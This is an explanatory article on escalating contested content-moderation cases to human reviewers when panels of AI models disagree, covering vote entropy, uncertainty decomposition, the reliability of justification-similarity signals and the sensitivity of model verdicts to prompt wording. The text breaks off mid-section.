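# Routing morally contested cases to human reviewers when AI models disagree

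## What is being routed, and why a person is asked

Routing by disagreement divides decisions between AI models and people. Several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions, judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person decides. The method suits organizations that have more cases than their staff can read and that do not trust a single model with all of them.

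Content moderation, or deciding which posts an online platform keeps and which it removes, is a common testing ground. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that share decisions between people and machines, uses it as its worked example. Platforms handle so many messages that they have to automate most of this work. But moderation policies are vague and change often, irony and hyperbole mislead models, and a message may refer to an event that happened somewhere else.

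### One post, from panel to decision

In a hypothetical case, a user comments on a news report about public money for religious schools. The user writes that anyone who still holds the faith in question is a brainwashed fool, and that taxpayers should not pay to raise more of them. The platform's policy permits harsh criticism of religion but forbids degrading people for their religion, and the post does some of both.

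The platform sends the post to a panel, which is a set of models, or differently prompted copies of one model, that judge the same case independently. The example is based on the panel that Wawer and Chudziak (2026) built from five copies of one model in *Knowing When to Escalate*. Each copy's prompt stressed one consideration: psychological harm, cultural and situational context, the platform's own norms, free expression, or the law. Each copy returned a verdict (keep or remove), a written justification and its stated confidence. Suppose the copies prompted on harm, context and platform norms return "remove", and the copies prompted on free expression and the law return "keep".

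The system now computes a disagreement signal, a number meant to show how unsettled the case is. The simplest is the majority's share of the votes, here three out of five, or 0.6. If that number is below a set threshold, the system hands the case to a person. Wawer and Chudziak set their threshold at 0.8 before they ran their test, so at least four of the five copies had to agree. (Their full method also compares the written justifications.) With five members and two possible verdicts, only a three-to-two vote falls below 0.8. The invented post therefore goes to a person, but if one more copy had said remove, the system would have taken it down without anyone reading it.

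When a post falls below the threshold, the panel abstains (gives no verdict) and the system escalates the post to a human reviewer. The system's coverage is the share of posts that clear the threshold and are decided without a person. The reviewer reads the escalated post, the thread around it and the policy, and decides to keep the post, so the platform leaves it up. If her screen showed the majority's "remove", her decision is an override, a decision against the machine's verdict. Showing her that verdict risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing the case oneself.

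The reviewer's role depends largely on what happens to the post while it waits for her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, calls a human contribution strictly corrective when the process would have produced a decision anyway and the person can only veto, change or confirm it. Her role is corrective if the platform removes the post on the models' majority vote and lets her restore it, but more than corrective if the platform makes no decision until she acts. The law may classify these cases differently. The same paper cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so involving a person later in the process may not be enough to make a decision a human one.

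Split votes of this kind are not always rare. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. The classifiers split five to four, in one direction or the other, on 10.1%. These were small models by current standards, and eight of them were trained on eight different collections of labeled posts, so some of the splits may come from differences in what each collection counted as offensive. The 10.1% figure doesn't predict how often a modern panel would split, but a platform that sent even a fraction of that share to human reviewers would need a great many reviewers.

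### Two reasons to ask a person

One reason to escalate is accuracy. The automatic verdict may be wrong, and a person may do better, often because they have or can find information the models lack. The other reason is authority. The case requires a choice between values, and a person should make that choice and answer for it, even if nobody can prove any verdict correct. Discussions of human oversight tend not to separate these reasons. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) reports the common view that the human in the loop is a control that guarantees accountability and prevents undesirable consequences. A single reviewer may do both, but a case can call for only one.

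A different post contains a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use among themselves. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives this as an example of a clear task with an ambiguous input, because whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Suppose the policy expressly lets members of the group use the word about themselves. The panel sees only the text and splits three to two. The reviewer opens the author's profile, sees that the author belongs to the group, and keeps the post. She did not have to weigh one value against another. Her review served only to make the decision accurate, and a program that fetched the profile for the panel might have done that just as well.

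Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, base their routing rules on a similar idea. When the copies disagree and their justifications also differ, Wawer and Chudziak take this as a sign that the copies interpret the post differently, and the default is to seek more context or run another round of deliberation. When the copies describe the post similarly but reach opposite verdicts, the default is to send it to a person.

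The post about believers is a contested case, meaning that informed people reach different verdicts because they weigh values differently. The reviewer can read the whole thread, look up the author and consult a lawyer, but she will still have to decide how much contempt believers should put up with so that others may attack their faith freely. Another reviewer with the same information might decide the other way, and neither would be mistaken. Accuracy is therefore not a reason to send the case to a person, since there is no correct verdict that she is more likely to reach than the models.

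If a model could predict reviewers' decisions reliably enough, it would remove the need for review where the aim is accuracy, but not where the aim is authority. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes what giving reasons does in law: it supports the accountability and legitimacy of the deciding body, guides other people, binds the decision-maker in later cases, and restrains her through social pressure to justify what she did. Predicting a reviewer's verdict puts nobody under that pressure, and neither does having a reviewer click "keep" and move on. The authority argument therefore supports review only where the reviewer has to give reasons and somebody can hold her to them.

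A harder objection is that the reviewer may be the wrong person to ask. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* distinguishes a practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker who oversees individual decisions, from a strategic decision-maker, who often decides on values and long-term matters. A moderator working through a queue is a practical decision-maker. She applies the platform's policy, and if the policy doesn't cover how to rank free expression against protection from insult, it is not obvious that she has the standing to decide. On this view, the post about believers should go to whoever writes the policy, and the reviewer's job is to recognize that.

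Any reviewer who can open a profile will do for the reclaimed slur, but for the post about believers, the choice of reviewer partly determines the outcome. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Republicans, Democrats and Independents in the United States whether comments offended them, and measured agreement between the groups with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The closest pair, Democrats and Independents, reached 0.43. That was still higher than the best agreement between any of the groups and a machine, so there is some reason to ask a person even here, but the result doesn't help a platform decide which person to ask.

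A system's purpose also determines what counts as a routing mistake. A false alarm is an escalated case that did not need a person, and a missed case is one that needed a person but was decided automatically. The reclaimed slur is a false alarm for a system meant only to leave value choices to people, and the post about believers is a false alarm for a system meant only to catch errors. If all five copies had voted to remove that post, a system meant to protect human authority would have missed a case, even if the reviewer would also have removed it.

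### Annotator disagreement as a stand-in

To test whether a panel finds contested cases, an experimenter needs to know which cases are contested. Establishing this takes a lot of work, because a group of people must be given all the relevant facts about each post and asked for their verdicts and reasons. Researchers usually settle for the verdicts of annotators, the people who labeled the items in an existing dataset. If the dataset keeps each annotator's label and not just the majority label, the spread of labels measures annotator disagreement.

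Wawer and Chudziak use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which preserves each annotator's ratings. For every item, they compute the standard deviation of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They treat the top quarter of items as high-disagreement cases and test whether the panel can identify them. Because this cutoff is relative, about a quarter of the items will count as high-disagreement however much or little the annotators differ overall. Wawer and Chudziak call the measure an "operational proxy" for review priority and say that it does not directly label value pluralism.

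Annotators disagree for several reasons, and only one of them is a conflict of values. Some labels are careless. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, defines error as an annotator's failure to follow the instructions, and the remedy is to retrain or filter annotators. In other cases the instructions or the item are unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the example of tagging "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One annotator will choose location and another organization, for reasons unrelated to their values.

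Missing context is another source of disagreement, and probably a large one in moderation. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes how raters who see a comment in isolation have to guess its context, and their guesses differ. A rater who thinks the comment is a reply to someone else's abuse, for example, may not call it toxic. The paper also cites an earlier study in which extra context changed people's judgments on most comments. Even a single annotator may be inconsistent, because a person's state of mind changes over time, as *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) notes in its summary of earlier taxonomies.

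There is some reason to think that the remaining part, which the proxy is supposed to capture, is substantial. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements over offensive language into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity dominant. But subjectivity covers more than clashes of values. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. They had originally chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators had interpreted the comment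 differently, which people may do even if they hold exactly the same values.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* lists the same remedy for subjectivity and ambiguity, which is to improve the instructions and refine the labeling scheme. This makes sense for someone who wants consistent data. For the post about believers, however, better instructions would have to specify which value takes priority. The annotators would then agree and the measured disagreement would fall, but the conflict would remain as sharp among everyone who had not received the instructions.

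Low disagreement can also mislead because of who is in the group. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot on a crowdsourcing platform, 66% of the annotators were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. For the main study they reserved at least six places per item for each political group. Without such quotas, a comment that divides the country can look settled because few people from one side labeled it. A panel that matches annotator disagreement well has therefore shown that it can find items that a particular group of people disagreed on. Whether it also finds contested cases depends on who was in the group and how much they knew.

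### Earlier work on abstaining and asking

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer goes back to the automatic reading of printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied decision theory to smudged and badly printed characters, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The theory assumed complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, but these are usually unknown in real problems, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Two later lines of work, selective prediction and learning to defer, build on the reject option. In selective prediction, a model abstains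 where its answer is least reliable. In learning to defer, training takes account of what a particular person is likely to get right.

Chow's system had one judge. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky used disagreement among several models to choose what to ask. They trained an even-numbered committee on the same examples, then looked for an input that half the members classified as positive and half as negative. They asked a "teacher" to classify that input, added the answer to the training examples and trained the committee again. They chose an even split because the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. In their simplest test, the models had to estimate a hidden number between 0 and 1. The average error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of examples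 when the questions were random, and exponentially when the committee chose them.

The committee's questions were used to train its models, whereas a moderation panel refers a post to somebody for a decision. The teacher of 1992 was also a mathematical function rather than a person. The models could in principle match it exactly, so every question had a right answer, just as every smudged character in Chow's problem had originally been a particular letter or digit. Both methods belong to the accuracy purpose. A panel that uses the split vote for posts like the one about believers is applying it to questions that may have no right answer.

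## How disagreement among models is measured

### Votes and their entropy

Researchers often convert a vote, such as the three-to-two split on the post about believers, into entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If p is the share of the panel that returned "remove", the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A five-to-nothing vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a four-to-one vote has 0.72, and a three-to-two vote has 0.97. The maximum is 1 bit, for an even split, which a panel of five cannot produce. Most of the increase comes from the first dissenter, and the second adds only 0.25 bits.

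With two possible verdicts, entropy and the majority's share rank cases by disagreement in the same order. A platform that escalates posts when fewer than four of five models agree would escalate the same posts with an entropy threshold anywhere between 0.72 and 0.97. The rankings can differ only when there are three or more possible verdicts. If the panel can also choose to attach a warning label, votes of 3–2–0 and 3–1–1 have the same majority share, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37, because the minority is also split in the 3–1–1 vote.

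Both measures are coarse. With five members and two verdicts, each can take only three values, so thousands of cases in a large queue have the same score. A vote also doesn't show how close each member came to voting the other way, so a model that would answer "remove" 51 times out of 100 counts as much as one that always would.

### Undecided models and opposed models

The entropy of the models' average probability does not distinguish models that disagree from models that are each undecided. Suppose the system estimates each model's probability of answering "remove", for instance by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. If four models each give 50% on one post, their average is 50% and the entropy of that average is 1 bit. If two models give 0% and two give 100% on another post, the average and entropy are the same, even though these models have firm and opposite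 verdicts.

To tell the two posts apart, one divides the total entropy into two parts:

entropy of the panel's average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

For the four models at 50%, each model's own entropy is 1 bit, which equals the total, so disagreement is zero. For the models at 0% and 100%, each model's own entropy is zero, so disagreement is the full 1 bit. Most cases lie in between. If two models give 20% and two give 80%, the total is still 1 bit and each model's own entropy is 0.72 bits, so disagreement is the remaining 0.28 bits.

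The disagreement term is also the average distance between each member's probabilities and the panel's average. *CoE* (2026), a method for panels of different language models, computes it this way, measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method first groups answers that mean the same thing, so it also works when models reply in free text.

Votes alone do not allow this division. Recording only a model's vote treats the model as certain, which sets its own entropy to zero and makes all of the vote entropy count as disagreement. If the four models at 50% had to vote, they would fail to agree seven times out of eight by chance alone, and a system that recorded only the votes would count their indecision as disagreement.

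*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the members' average entropy usually counts as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input and which no better model can remove. Disagreement between the members counts as epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more training could reduce. This makes sense for a factual question, where two models with opposite answers cannot both be right. For the post about believers, it assumes without argument that one of the answers must be wrong. Wawer and Chudziak object that the decomposition treats all disagreement as something better models could resolve. Disagreement may instead come from competing values, missing context or sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and the probabilities are the same whatever the cause.

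The name given to disagreement also depends on how an organization uses its models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares two plans for the same set of models. If the organization will eventually deploy just one, disagreement is uncertainty about which model that will be, and it adds to the expected loss. If the organization will always act on the models' average, it has no model left to choose, and the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of that averaged predictor.

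*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* reports that when one model reads several clarified versions of a prompt, the spread between versions counts as aleatoric. A panel of differently prompted copies of one model is arguably closer to this case than to a set of different models. Calling the panel's disagreement "epistemic" therefore does not establish whether a better model would resolve it.

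### Repeated samples, different prompts, different models

An organization can collect answers to compare by sampling one model repeatedly, giving one model different prompts, or asking different models. Repeated sampling needs only one model and one prompt. It measures how stable the model's answer is, so it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this failure with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different vendors. They measured disagreement between models as the gap between how similar a model's answers were to one another and how similar they were to the other models' answers. To keep the comparison fair, they drew ten answers in total, either all from one model or two from each of the five.

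Across ten tasks, the measure that included the other models was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It helped most where a model gave consistent answers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones showed significantly more disagreement with other models than the right ones. This difference was weaker where the model was inconsistent. Disagreement between models was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation, so the result supports the accuracy purpose much more than the authority purpose.

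Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that a set of nearly identical models produces little disagreement even when the model under test is wrong. Using models from independent vendors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the models may share much of their training data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble, a set of models used together, can access from the part it cannot. The members' votes cannot reveal a gap in knowledge that affects all of them in the same way.

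It is even harder for a panel to detect that information is missing from the case itself. If a user asks "Who won the race?", several models may all assume the same race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, add a third part to the entropy for such cases. They generate clarified versions of the input and measure how much the answer changes between them. Variation across clarified versions is a reason to ask for clarification, while variation across models is a reason to improve the model. If uncertainty remains once the input is clear, the model can only abstain.

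Vashurin and colleagues tested which signal best detects incomplete questions. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random incomplete question above a random complete one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On questions the researchers had damaged, variation in answers across clarified versions of the question scored 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the models, while ordinary disagreement between models reading the unclarified question scored 0.60 to 0.71. On naturally ambiguous questions, variation across clarified versions scored 0.60 to 0.67, and ordinary disagreement scored 0.45 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. These were question-answering tasks, and moderation may differ. But the reclaimed slur poses the same kind of problem, because a panel could easily agree on a wrong assumption about who wrote it.

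Prompting copies of one model to prioritize different considerations tests whether the verdict depends on those priorities. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to measuring a conflict of values. However, all the copies share the same gaps in knowledge, and none will prioritize a consideration that nobody wrote into a prompt. Different models vary in knowledge, training and values all at once, so a disagreement among them does not show which of these caused it.

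### Merging the verdicts instead

Another approach is to average out disagreement between models. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe personal conflicts. Several models scored how acceptable each dilemma was, from 0 to 1, under five moral theories, including utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duties and rules). The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden yes-or-no answer under each theory and that each model's score is a noisy estimate of it. It estimates how noisy each model is, gives the more reliable ones more weight, and computes the probability that the answer is yes.

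Combining models' scores can produce a definite answer even when the models disagree. Suppose both answers start out equally likely, and each of five models' scores is twice as likely under the answer it favors as under the other. If all five favor "acceptable", the odds for that answer are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If three favor "acceptable" and two don't, the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%. With a cutoff of one half, both dilemmas are labeled acceptable and neither goes to a human reviewer.

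Yuan and colleagues then took the model furthest from the consensus and retrained its internal representation of the theory in question. In one test, this raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with the consensus on deontology from 38 to 59 on a scale of 100. When the panel contained only four Llama models, which agreed poorly with each other, the same retraining made agreement worse. The researchers take this as a sign that their method does not create a consensus where there is none.

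They also accept that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and they aim for a coherent reference rather than the truth. They try to distinguish a plausible minority view from a model's misunderstanding of a theory. But if the dissenting view is plausible, retraining the model that produced it removes the disagreement that would have sent the dilemma to a human reviewer.

### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

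Wawer and Chudziak keep the disagreement and try to sort it by comparing the justifications given with the verdicts. They took the technique from *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to transcripts of mathematics tutoring. In that study, two copies of one model, prompted with different personalities, classified the tutors' remarks into categories such as "instruction" and "encouragement".

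Tajik and colleagues turned each copy's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the texts are alike. Over 9,746 pairs, copies that chose the same category gave more similar reasons on average (0.957) than copies that chose different categories (0.904). The copies chose different categories but gave closely matched reasons in only 3% of the pairs.

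Wawer and Chudziak focus on that rare combination. They first tested it on 600 items for a 2026 workshop paper, then on 1,000 items in *Knowing When to Escalate*. In the larger test, each of the five copies wrote out how it interpreted the comment, which considerations mattered, how it traded them off, and its verdict. An embedding model converted the five texts into vectors, and the system averaged the cosine similarity over the ten pairs. It counted the reasons as similar if this average was at least 0.72, and the verdicts as agreed if the majority's share was at least 0.80.

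The two tests together define four states. When the reasons are similar, Wawer and Chudziak call the result convergent agreement or convergent disagreement, depending on the verdicts. When the reasons differ, they call it divergent agreement or divergent disagreement. They interpret convergent disagreement as a sign of a value conflict, and divergent disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, missing context or noise.

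*Knowing When to Escalate* ran the copies on GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The targets were the quarter of items on which annotators disagreed most. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that are targets) with recall (the share of targets that the signal flags).

| Signal | What it uses | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | one copy's rating of its own certainty | 0.61 | 0.47 |
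| Self-consistency | ten samples from one copy | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy | five verdicts | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic uncertainty | ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Dissimilarity of reasons | five justifications | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four states | five verdicts and five justifications | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Supervised classifier | verdicts, justifications, stated confidence and 200 labeled items | 0.73 | 0.56 |

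The four states beat every other signal except the supervised classifier, which had a slightly higher AUROC but a lower F1. The four states' AUROC of 0.72 means that they wrongly rank the less disputed item higher in about 28 of 100 random pairs. Their correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. The comparison with the supervised classifier slightly favors the four states because, although they need no training data, Wawer and Chudziak chose the 0.72 threshold by trying several values on 200 other items that annotators had rated.

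The F1 of 0.59 is hard to reconstruct because the paper does not specify the rule for flagging items. The verdicts split on 762 of the 1,000 items, and the top quarter contains about 250. Even if a rule that flagged every split caught all 250, its F1 would be about 0.49, close to the result for vote entropy. To score 0.59, the four-state method must have flagged fewer items.

### What the four states support

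The items were distributed as follows. Human disagreement means annotator disagreement, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Items | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agreed | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | different | agreed | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | split | 635 | 0.73 |

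Human disagreement varies more with whether the models' verdicts agree than with how similar their reasons are. It averages 0.74 for items with split verdicts and 0.38 for items with agreed verdicts. Among the split items, those with similar reasons and those with dissimilar reasons differ by only 0.08. In the earlier test that Wawer and Chudziak ran with another base model, DeepSeek-V3, in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, this difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. They had predicted four levels of human disagreement but found two clusters, one for agreed verdicts and one for split verdicts.

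The annotators disagreed far more about the 41 items on which the copies reached the same verdict for similar reasons than about the items on which they reached the same verdict for different reasons. This is a problem for the interpretation, because the 41 items should be the easiest of all if similar reasons mean a shared understanding. The group is small, but the workshop test found the same pattern, with means of 0.67 and 0.36.

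Human disagreement is higher when the models give similar reasons, whether or not their verdicts agree. It averages 0.76 on the 168 items with similar reasons and 0.64 on the other 832. In the same data, however, human disagreement tends to rise as the reasons become less similar, with a correlation of 0.38. Both results can hold only if the relation reverses somewhere along the scale, so similarity is hard to interpret as a measure of shared understanding.

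Similarity may partly reflect the comment's subject. A comment about an identifiable group could lead all five copies to write about groups, harm and speech, even if they interpreted it differently. The example on the workshop poster fits this suspicion. A user complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. Two copies returned "remove" and three "keep", and the average similarity was 0.78, so the item counted as convergent disagreement. Yet the harm copy's response described "these people" as an out-group and cited a risk of incitement, while the context copy's response described a political grievance with no attack on anyone's identity. Wawer and Chudziak concede in the later paper that the vague reference and the lack of surrounding conversation may have contributed to the split.

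A model's justification may also not give the real reasons for its verdict, because a model can produce a verdict first and then a plausible defense of it. Wawer and Chudziak say that their method measures only the surface of the text, and Tajik and colleagues likewise treat such texts as artifacts to analyze, not as evidence of real reasoning. In the moderation test, each justification also includes the final judgment, so the measure of reasons partly reflects the verdict it is supposed to be compared with.

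When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five copies of the model the same prompt and changed only the random seed, the F1 score fell to 0.50, one point below the score for dissimilarity of reasons with that panel. So the advantage comes from the difference in perspectives, not from sampling one model five times. It also depends on which perspectives the designer includes. The score was 0.53 without the harm prompt, 0.54 without the free-expression prompt, and 0.60 with two extra prompts. Whoever writes the prompts therefore influences which posts are sent to a human reviewer.

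Changing the base model made less difference. The four states scored 0.57 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 with MiniMax M3, beating dissimilarity of reasons by at least seven points in both cases. The pattern therefore recurred with different models, but each panel again consisted of copies of a single model, so the tests don't show how a mixed panel would behave.

All the items come from one public, English-language corpus that is older than the models, so the models may have seen it in training. Wawer and Chudziak also did not measure how much the results vary from run to run. The results support only the claim that comparing justifications improves the prediction of annotator disagreement on this corpus. Whether such disagreement reflects ignorance or a conflict of values is a separate question.

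### From states to actions

In the workshop version, the system decided every item with agreed verdicts and escalated every item with split verdicts. The justifications could help explain an escalation but did not affect whether it happened. Wawer and Chudziak's follow-up, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, changed this by assigning a default action to each state. Split verdicts now go straight to a person only if the reasons are similar, and otherwise lead to a search for context or more deliberation. Agreed verdicts still take effect automatically, but if the reasons differ, the system records the different explanations.

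The system overrides these defaults and sends a case to a person, even if all five copies agree, when the risk of harm is high or the law requires it. When the risk is low and review is expensive, the system may accept the majority's verdict on a split case and record the explanations.

The change would greatly reduce the number of cases escalated to people. At the shares found in the 1,000-item test, the workshop rule would escalate 76.2% of the items, while the follow-up's defaults would escalate 12.7% and send 63.5% to a search for context. These were stratified samples, so the shares in a live queue would differ. The reduction depends entirely on separating splits with similar reasons from splits with different reasons, but annotators disagreed almost as much on one kind as on the other. In the follow-up's check of 600 items, the means were 0.78 for similar reasons and 0.75 for different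 reasons.

The similarity threshold that separates escalations from searches for context is also partly a matter of choice. In the workshop test, Wawer and Chudziak set it one standard deviation above the average similarity, so only a minority of items can be expected to exceed it, however the model copies reason. A lower threshold would turn many searches for context into escalations for the same posts.

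The evidence also raises doubts about the default for agreed verdicts. The follow-up describes items with similar reasons and agreed verdicts as the most straightforward case for automation. In its own data, however, mean human disagreement was 0.64 for those items and 0.35 for items with different reasons and agreed verdicts, though the smaller group had only 24 items. If the annotators' disagreement over the items with similar reasons was about values, a system meant to leave such choices to people would be deciding them automatically because the models were unanimous or nearly so.

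## What the disagreement signal picks up

A platform that wants people to make its value choices needs a way to find contested cases. But models can disagree for reasons other than a conflict of values, and Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot identify the reason.

### Four causes of a split vote

One cause is a value conflict, as in the post about believers. More facts would not bring the copies together.

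A three-to-two vote can also result from some models' ignorance. Suppose a comment consists of a number that members of a hate group use as a greeting. Models whose training data included the code return "remove", and the others treat it as a harmless number and return "keep". A sentence in the prompt explaining the code would end the split. Sending the comment to a reviewer who doesn't know the code either wouldn't help.

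Missing context is different because training cannot supply it. The panel that split over the reclaimed slur could not know who wrote the post. Cases like this seem to be common in moderation. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. Moderators disputed about one case in seven, often over conduct such as trolling, where the user's intent is hard to read from the post. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision, so some of the disputes may have been between a moderator and a tool. The language models tested in the study also struggled with the disputed cases. Escalating these cases may not help much, since a reviewer can read the whole thread and still not know what the user meant.

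The fourth cause of disagreement is wording. If a model returns "keep" for one phrasing of a case and "remove" for another with the same facts, a panel of differently prompted copies may disagree because of how the prompts are worded.

The vote looks the same in all four situations, so the only way to tell them apart is to change the prompt and ask again. The system can add the missing context, explain the unfamiliar term or reword the case. A split that remains after all of these changes is a better candidate for a value conflict than an untested one. Vashurin and colleagues' clarified versions of a question are one such check for missing context. Each check requires more model calls, though, and somebody has to guess which context or fact is missing.

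### How often rewording changes a verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures sensitivity to wording with 2,939 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Yuan and colleagues also used. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in each version. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all preserved the core moral conflict.

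In a separate test on 100 of the original dilemmas, the researchers changed only the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system message (a separate field where developers set a model's task), or removed them and let the model give free-form advice.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same text three times | 4–13%, depending on the model |
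| Trivial details of the text | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as repeating the question did, so the models can ignore irrelevant detail. Their verdicts changed much more often when the same events appeared as a third-person story or as a first-person account without the forum's jargon. The effect of the persuasive remarks is harder to interpret because some of them added information that could justify a different verdict, such as a narrator's admission that he had reacted this way before. The last row probably overstates the effect of wording, since another model had to translate the free-form advice into a verdict, and about a fifth of the replies blamed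 nobody in particular or gave no verdict.

In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault in the original version. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

On average, pairs of the four models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of dilemmas and differed on about 29%. Changing the point of view from which a dilemma was told altered a single model's verdict nearly as often, in 24% of cases. Whether a panel disagrees may therefore depend nearly as much on how a user tells the story as on which models are on the panel.

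When dilemmas were reworded, verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54% of tests, while verdicts against the other party changed in only 9%. The estimated chance that a rewrite would change a model's verdict was 15–25% when its repeated answers to the original text were nearly uniform, and 35–55% when they varied a lot. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that wording matters most in morally ambiguous cases, but they measured ambiguity by how much the models' answers varied, not by how much people disagreed.

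If that is right, a panel could flag many contested cases for the wrong reason. Its models would disagree because of phrasing, which would matter because the cases are close. The signal would still predict annotator disagreement fairly well. But a reviewer told that the panel "disagreed about values" would be misinformed, and a small change in the prompts would send her a different set of close cases.

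The control in which Wawer and Chudziak changed only the random seed measures the effect of sampling, so it does not rule out an effect of wording. One could measure that effect by giving the five copies five paraphrases of the harm prompt. If the copies then disagree nearly as often as they do with the harm and free-expression prompts, the original disagreement is weak evidence about values.

More deliberate reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem. In a similar test, four models that write out long reasoning before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. However, all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

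### One model's confidence and its sub-questions

A cheaper system would use one model instead of a panel and escalate the cases it is least confident about. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Most comments are plainly not toxic, so Yadav oversampled the disputed ones. The comments to escalate were the quarter on which raters were most evenly divided.

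The model is a commercial product that Yadav does not name. It returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $25 per million comments. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment in one call. The main question was whether the comment is toxic. Six others covered kinds of toxicity: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. The last three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person.

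Yadav compared two signals. One is the model's own confidence, or how far its answer to the main question lies from 50%. If p is the probability of "toxic", the uncertainty score is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. The other signal, which Yadav calls decomposition-spread, is the average entropy of the answers about the six kinds of toxicity.

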